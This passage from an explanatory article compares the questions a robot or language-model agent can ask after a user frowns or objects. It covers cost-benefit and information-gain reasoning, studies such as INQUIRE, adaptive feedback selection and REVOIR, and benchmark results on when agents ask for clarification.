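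These deliveries all cross the same table. On other tables, the robot needs to know what was wrong, and in this example it can always learn that from the person's reason. For five deliveries on other tables, the net benefit is about 53 seconds for the reason question, 27 for confirmation and 16 for correction.

The example assumes that people answer truthfully, that the robot learns nothing from later reactions, and that every second of a person's time is equally valuable. The 20-second figure is also invented, and a real robot would have to estimate it. But the estimate can be rough. With five deliveries left on the same table, asking for the reason remains the best choice for any figure between about 8 and 34 seconds.

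### Why bits per second is a poor substitute

An agent can compare the questions without putting a value on a good delivery by dividing each question's information gain by its answer time. With the gains and times given earlier, confirmation yields 0.29 bits per second, the reason question 0.26 and correction 0.07. The reason question would beat confirmation only if the person answered it within about 6.3 seconds.

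This ranking depends heavily on how long people take to answer. The reason question would be well ahead, at 0.45 bits per second, with the 4.07-second average, which leaves out the cases where the experimenter repeated the question. A correction would also beat confirmation if the person could give it within about 5.9 seconds, for example by saying "go left" instead of moving the arm.

Both averages are also for closed questions, but the 1.85 bits are for an open one. The closed question "Was I too close to the laptop?" has a 30% chance of a "yes" and yields 0.88 bits, or 0.12 bits per second at the 7.17-second average.

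Even with accurate times, the robot shouldn't choose its question after a frown by maximising bits per second. That rule selects confirmation whether one delivery remains or ten. It also gives the robot no reason to stay silent, because every question with an uncertain answer has a positive score. And it counts all information as equally useful. If the person owns four mugs and the robot has no idea which is their favourite, asking would yield two bits. That is more than any of the three questions about the route would yield, but the answer wouldn't improve the route.

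A ratio makes more sense when the agent has a fixed amount of the person's time to fill, as in a ten-minute training session. It can also be a reasonable guide when one question's ratio is much higher than the others'. After "no, not like that", confirmation yields about 0.09 bits per second, so the reason question has the higher ratio unless the answer takes more than about 19 seconds.

### INQUIRE: one measure for four kinds of question

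In *INQUIRE* (2022), Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues presented the first algorithm to compare several kinds of question using a single measure of information gain. Their robot can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a choice between two paths, or a yes-or-no verdict on one path. Like Jeon and colleagues, they treat every answer as a choice from a set.

| Kind of question | What the person chooses from | What the robot concludes |
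|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path from the starting point | The chosen path is better than all the others |
| Correction | Every path from the starting point | The chosen path is better than the robot's |
| Preference | Two paths | The chosen path is better than the other one |
| Yes-or-no verdict | "Good" or "bad" | "Good" favours the robot's path over the others, and "bad" favours the others |

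Before each question, the robot generates a random sample of paths and works with a sample of reward functions that the person might have. It calculates how likely each reward function makes each answer, and from this the information gain of every question it could ask. It finds the best question of each kind, then picks the kind with the highest value of

information gain / log(cost)

After the answer, it adjusts its sample of reward functions to fit everything the person has told it so far, and repeats the process.

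Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a verdict. A demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict, but log 20 is only about 1.9 times log 5, so the robot will choose a demonstration over a verdict if it yields twice as much information.

Dividing by the logarithm of the cost instead of the cost itself can change the decision. In the mug example, dividing the bits by the costs gives 0.19 for confirmation and 0.11 for correction, so the robot would ask for confirmation. Dividing by the logarithms gives 0.60 and 0.64, so it would ask for a correction. The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost. If a designer multiplied all four costs by ten, the logarithm of a demonstration's cost would be only 1.35 times that of a verdict's.

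Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated problems: estimating a set of weights directly, controlling a simple moving system, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When all questions cost the same, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for preferences. In the weight-estimation problem, which did not allow demonstrations, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 of its 20 questions and then for preferences. After the researchers added the costs, the robot asked many more yes-or-no questions, which it had not consistently chosen before. It asked them early in the control problem, midway through weight estimation, and at intervals throughout the spacecraft task.

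On average, the robot learned better than robots that used only one kind of question or always asked for three demonstrations followed by preferences. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, where a second demonstration mostly repeats the first. A robot asking about a frown is in a similar position, because it needs to ask about the situation in which the person frowned.

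The teacher in these tests was a program that always gave the best answer it could find, and the robot treated all four kinds of answer as equally reliable. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that human errors would affect each kind differently. A clumsy demonstration may still be roughly right, but a mistaken verdict is the opposite of what the person meant. A robot that allowed for this might ask fewer yes-or-no questions than it did in the simulations. INQUIRE also doesn't include asking for a reason, so it can't show when asking why would be best.

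### Adaptive feedback selection

Anand and Saisubramanian, with three colleagues, published a fuller version of their adaptive querying method in 2026, including a test with a real robot arm. The robot can already do its task but does not know which side effects the person minds. It chooses which situations to ask about and which question format to use.

To choose which situations to ask about, the robot first groups those with similar features, such as all the positions where it would pass over something fragile. After each round of answers, it checks how far they differed from its predictions. It then asks more questions about the groups it predicted worst, but still includes at least one situation from every group.

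To choose a format f, it picks the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here ψ is the probability that the person will answer in that format, and C is the effort of answering. The second term makes the robot more likely to try formats it has rarely used. In that term, t is the number of the current round, n is the number of answers the robot has received in that format, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

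V measures the mismatch that remains between the person's answers and the robot's predictions after the robot has learned from those answers, although the paper describes it as information gain. Dividing by V makes sense because a small V means that the robot can now reproduce what the person told it, which should raise the score. When the robot chooses situations, it instead compares new answers with its old predictions, so a large mismatch means that it still has a lot to learn.

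For example, suppose a person answers 90% of approval questions, which have a cost of 1 and leave a mismatch of 0.4, and 60% of correction questions, which have a cost of 3 and leave a mismatch of 0.1. Ignoring the second term, approval questions score 0.9 / (1 × 0.4) = 2.25 and correction questions score 0.6 / (3 × 0.1) = 2.0, so the robot asks for approval. If the mismatch after approval questions rose to 0.5, their score would fall to 1.8 and the robot would ask for a correction instead.

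This score only ranks the formats, so the robot needs a separate rule for when to stop asking. It stops when it reaches its limit on questioning or when the mismatch between its predictions and the person's answers falls below a threshold that the designer sets. In simulations, this threshold let the robot stop early and do about as well as when it continued to the limit. A low mismatch doesn't prove that the robot has understood the person, however, because it reflects only the answers the robot has already received.

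In three simulated tasks, adaptive selection caused side effects no more severe than those of the other methods. The robot sometimes took longer routes to achieve this. In a navigation task, its average travel cost was 64.8, compared with 51.4 for a robot that knew all the penalties in advance and 36.1 for one that ignored side effects.

### What happened with 30 people

In the main user study, a robot arm delivered a soft toy and a rigid box across a table with obstacles, some fragile. Thirty people first practised four ways of giving feedback: approving or rejecting an action, correcting it, choosing the safer of two actions, and demonstrating a safe one. They rated how likely they were to answer in each format and how much effort it took, and the robot used these ratings as ψ and C.

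Each person then taught the robot under four strategies. The first was the full adaptive method. The second chose the format adaptively but picked situations at random. The third chose situations adaptively but always asked for demonstrations. The fourth was the method of Ghosal and colleagues, which picks a format according to how reliably the person seems to answer in it. The table shows the average side-effect penalty and the average workload on a seven-point scale. Lower is better for both.

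| Strategy | Penalty | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive situations and format | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Format based on the person's reliability | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive situations, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Random situations, adaptive format | 11.55 | 2.26 |

The full method had the lowest penalty, but the paper reports no significance tests for the penalties. Its lead over the reliability-based method was 1.17 points, about the same as the standard error of the full method's average (1.21), so it could easily be due to chance. Its leads over the other two strategies were much larger, which suggests that asking about the right situations matters at least as much as asking in the right format.

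The workload results are weaker. The only significant difference between strategies was that people found the one combining random situations with an adaptive format less demanding than the reliability-based method (p = 0.033). Anand and Saisubramanian take the results as support for their prediction that the full method would reduce workload, but it did not differ significantly from any of the others. Among the formats, only approval and demonstration differed significantly (2.11 and 2.62, p = 0.026), so the study provides no clear evidence that corrections are harder to give than approvals.

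People rated the robot as more competent under the full method than under the two partial versions, but not significantly more competent than under the reliability-based method.

The robot in this study asked questions to prepare for its task, not in response to displeasure, and it never asked for a reason. But its correction format combined the other two questions. The robot first showed an action in simulation, and the real arm moved into position for a correction only if the person judged the action unsafe. People therefore made the physical effort of correcting the arm only when they had found a problem.

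### When to say nothing

The rule of subtracting cost from benefit tells an agent when to stop as well as what to ask. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues use it with information gain as the benefit:

score = information gain − cost

They proved that a robot that scores questions this way should stop as soon as its best question has a negative score. It doesn't need to look further ahead, because earlier answers can only reduce what it expects to learn from a later question.

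In later simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave smaller penalties to questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature, since people may find these easier to interpret. The stopping rule achieved a nearly optimal total of information minus penalties in all four test environments. To put the penalties on the same scale as bits of information, they adjusted them so that the score reached zero at about the point where simulated learning levelled off. This required knowing the simulated users' true preferences, but a household robot would not know its user's true preferences.

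The proof also doesn't apply to a robot that measures a question's benefit by how well it will act afterward. Such a robot may need two answers before it can do anything differently. For example, knowing which object to avoid may be useless until it also knows which side is clear. Each question then seems worthless alone, so the robot asks neither when it should ask both. It can avoid this by evaluating short sequences of questions as well as single ones.

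*Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries* (Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, 2018) describes an agent that could decide not to ask. It was learning to recognise the main dish, snack, fruit and drink in a lunch. On each turn, it could ask for an example of one of these categories, ask what an object in front of it was, or ask which features helped tell the categories apart. It simulated the possible answers and asked only if it expected the answer to improve a score. The score rewarded confident distinctions between objects and an even spread of examples across the categories.

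Being able to stay silent helped an agent most when the scene changed slowly. That agent spread its 60 questions over 374 turns, mostly asking soon after something had changed, while the other agents asked on every turn and collected many near-identical examples. It became significantly more accurate than all the others. When the scene changed on every turn, it did about as well as agents that asked questions in a fixed order.

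Asking about features early also helped. In the simpler of two tasks, agents that began with the feature question learned the categories after about 20 questions, while agents that never asked it needed about 40. An agent that picked its questions at random improved sharply whenever it happened to ask about features. This suggests that reason questions may help too, since they also direct an agent's attention to the features that matter. But one of the researchers answered all the questions, and ordinary users may be worse at naming useful features. The agent also didn't take the teacher's effort into account, and it asked for demonstrations in 32% to 52% of its questions.

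An agent can also wait before asking, since the person may volunteer the information. In the hallway experiment with a coffee-making robot, Stiber and colleagues found that people volunteered information after 58% of the robot's errors. A robot that asks as soon as it detects a frown may interrupt someone who is about to explain. If it pauses briefly and the person says "that's my laptop!", it no longer needs to ask what was wrong. It should stop moving while it waits, because people in the experiment reacted again to each further action after an error, and their comments became more negative. People in that hallway were often in groups, so someone alone at a desk may volunteer less.

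### Asking one question after another

After one question, an agent can use the same rule to decide whether to ask another. Suppose the person has confirmed that the route over the laptop was wrong, and one delivery remains. The robot's best guess, going left, now has a 67% chance of being right. By the same calculation as before, a reason would improve the delivery by an amount worth 3.3 seconds but take 7.2 seconds to give, and a correction would be worth 6.7 seconds but take 24.1. The robot should stop asking and go left. With ten deliveries left, both follow-ups are worthwhile, and the correction has the larger net benefit.

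Confirming first also protects the robot from invented faults, but takes slightly longer. Suppose a person with no complaint answers any question with a quick "it was fine". After an ambiguous frown, the person then spends an average of 5.6 seconds answering if the robot asks for the reason straight away, and 7.6 seconds if it asks for confirmation first and for the reason only after a "yes". If people instead invent a fault half the time when nothing was wrong, the direct question produces a false reason after 20% of detected frowns. The extra two seconds are worthwhile if a false reason would later waste more than about 10 seconds of the person's time. It usually will, because it can affect every route the robot plans.

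After "no, not like that", by contrast, the agent should ask for the reason without confirming the error first, unless a false reason would waste more than about two minutes of the person's time. Confirming first adds about three seconds and prevents a false reason only 2.5% of the time.

A combined question, such as "Was anything wrong with the way I went? If so, what?", can save a turn. But a question with several parts takes longer to understand, and people may answer only one part. If the robot asks "Was that wrong, why, and what should I have done?", it is also requesting a correction that it may not need once it knows the reason.

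A good sequence of questions also depends on the user's answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents don't always learn to adapt their questions to those answers. It compared two ways of choosing questions about how a user wants a response written. One was a language model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for the final response. The other was a much smaller statistical model that had learned which preferences tend to occur together and updated its estimates after every answer.

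When two simulated users answered the same question differently, the statistical model changed its next question 39–62% of the time, depending on the subject. The trained language model did so 0–28% of the time, and in mathematics it asked every user the same questions. The statistical model's final responses also matched users' preferences better, scoring 80.8% compared with 68.5%. A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question helped. A robot faces the same credit assignment problem when a person frowns at it.

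Reinforcement learning can still produce sensible sequences of requests in simpler settings. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, by Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, an agent searching for objects in simulated houses could ask for more detail about where it was, more detail about its goal, or an easier subgoal. It learned to ask for a subgoal only after trying to reach the main goal for a while, and to ask for less as it got closer. In unfamiliar conditions, it succeeded two to seven times as often as an agent that could not ask. However, about a quarter of its actions were requests. The simulated helper always answered, but few people would tolerate being asked that often.

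### Acting on a guess the person can reject

Instead of asking, the agent can act on its best guess and let the person object. After "no, not like that", the coffee robot has a 63% chance of being right if it goes left. It could say "Sorry, I'll go round the left side" and slowly set off. If the guess is right, the person doesn't have to do anything. If the person corrects the robot only when it is wrong, and corrections take as long as before, this takes about 8 seconds of their time on average, compared with about 23 if the robot asks for a correction straight away.

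Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this option into a method for language-model agents, REVOIR. The agent generates several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then proposes several questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer. Finally, it compares two values:

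value of asking = expected result after the answer − cost of the question and answer

value of acting = expected result now + expected improvement after a correction − cost of the correction

The agent asks only if the first value is higher. If the user can't correct the action, the last two terms disappear, and asking becomes more attractive.

The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the conversation ended after the agent's answer, a version that maximised information gain was slightly more accurate than REVOIR. But both that version and another uncertainty-based method asked more questions than REVOIR, 1.3 to 2.8 times as many with GPT-5.4-mini. Reducing uncertainty further helped a little, but often not enough to justify another question.

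When users could correct an answer, REVOIR was more accurate than all the other methods. In a test with a smaller model, it was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell once users could correct answers. The other methods kept asking questions and received corrections as well.

REVOIR also planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. An agent trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. The penalty for asking a question was close to zero in this test, so REVOIR must have skipped most questions because it predicted that the answers would make little difference to its plan.

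Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one step ahead and that they have not tested it with real users. A real user may fail to notice a wrong guess or may be too polite to reject it, and the agent would then take their silence as approval. Acting on a guess works best when the person can easily see the action and the agent can easily undo it. A coding assistant can try a different layout this way, but it should not delete a database on a guess.

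### How language-model agents choose in practice

Current agents often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate computers for simulated users with different habits, who sometimes left out requirements. Most of the omissions were in tasks that involved finding information, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of those cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

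The agents responded to instructions about when to check. In tasks that involved taking an action, they asked a question in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first, mostly to confirm it, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. But asking was not reliably associated with better results. Among attempts at the same task, those with a question did better than those without one for four models and worse for five.

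Other evidence suggests that a bad question can be worse than none. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a response that suited the user less than a generic one. More thinking time doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, and apparently used the extra effort to improve their answers rather than to consider what they needed to know.

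Timing affects the value of a question too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 task descriptions and gave it back to the agents at different points in their work. On short tasks that required software tools, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. Learning it halfway through raised the rate only to 44%. Details about which data to use lost their value more slowly.

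The paper's abstract says that clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none, but its results on software repair contradict this. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through those tasks succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. Agents also did better with late information about data, rules and background than with none. A coding assistant should therefore ask about a complaint before it starts reworking the code, but it should still ask if it notices the problem late.

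Gulati and colleagues also let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask about incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, so asking more often did not mean more success, although the models also differed in other ways. Newer models have overtaken all three, but results from *PersonaCUABench* suggest that models still struggle to choose the right question.

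None of these tests began with a displeased user. An agent that has received a complaint has an advantage over one facing an incomplete request, because it knows something it did is probably wrong. It can list the choices it made that the user hadn't specified, such as installing a new library, and ask about the one most likely to have caused the complaint. It should first check that the user hasn't already answered the question, since more than half of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* were about something the user had already stated.

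### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared all three questions after a detected negative reaction. The robot arm in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* asked only a yes-or-no question when it detected a reaction, and Hancock and colleagues' chatbot asked only what it should have said. Cakmak and Thomaz compared three similar kinds of question with the same group of people, but their robot asked scripted questions during lessons.

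Even the general idea of using a reaction as a cue for a question is still at an early stage. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), the human–robot interaction researcher Kate Candon suggested, as something to try next, that a person's reaction might be a good moment to ask for deliberate feedback. She also described a player who looked confused and upset after losing a life for the first time in a game with a robot partner, although the robot had done nothing wrong. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) still lists other ways of soliciting feedback as an open question, along with how to judge the feedback's quality.

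A direct comparison would need to include false alarms like that one, because they are the main reason to ask for confirmation first. Researchers could have a robot make planned errors, detect people's reactions, and choose one of the three questions at random each time. They would then measure how long people took to answer, how often they named a fault when nothing was wrong, and how well the robot did afterwards on the same task and on new ones. The answer times for "Why was that wrong?" would be especially useful, because a few extra seconds can determine whether it is a better question than "Was that wrong?"
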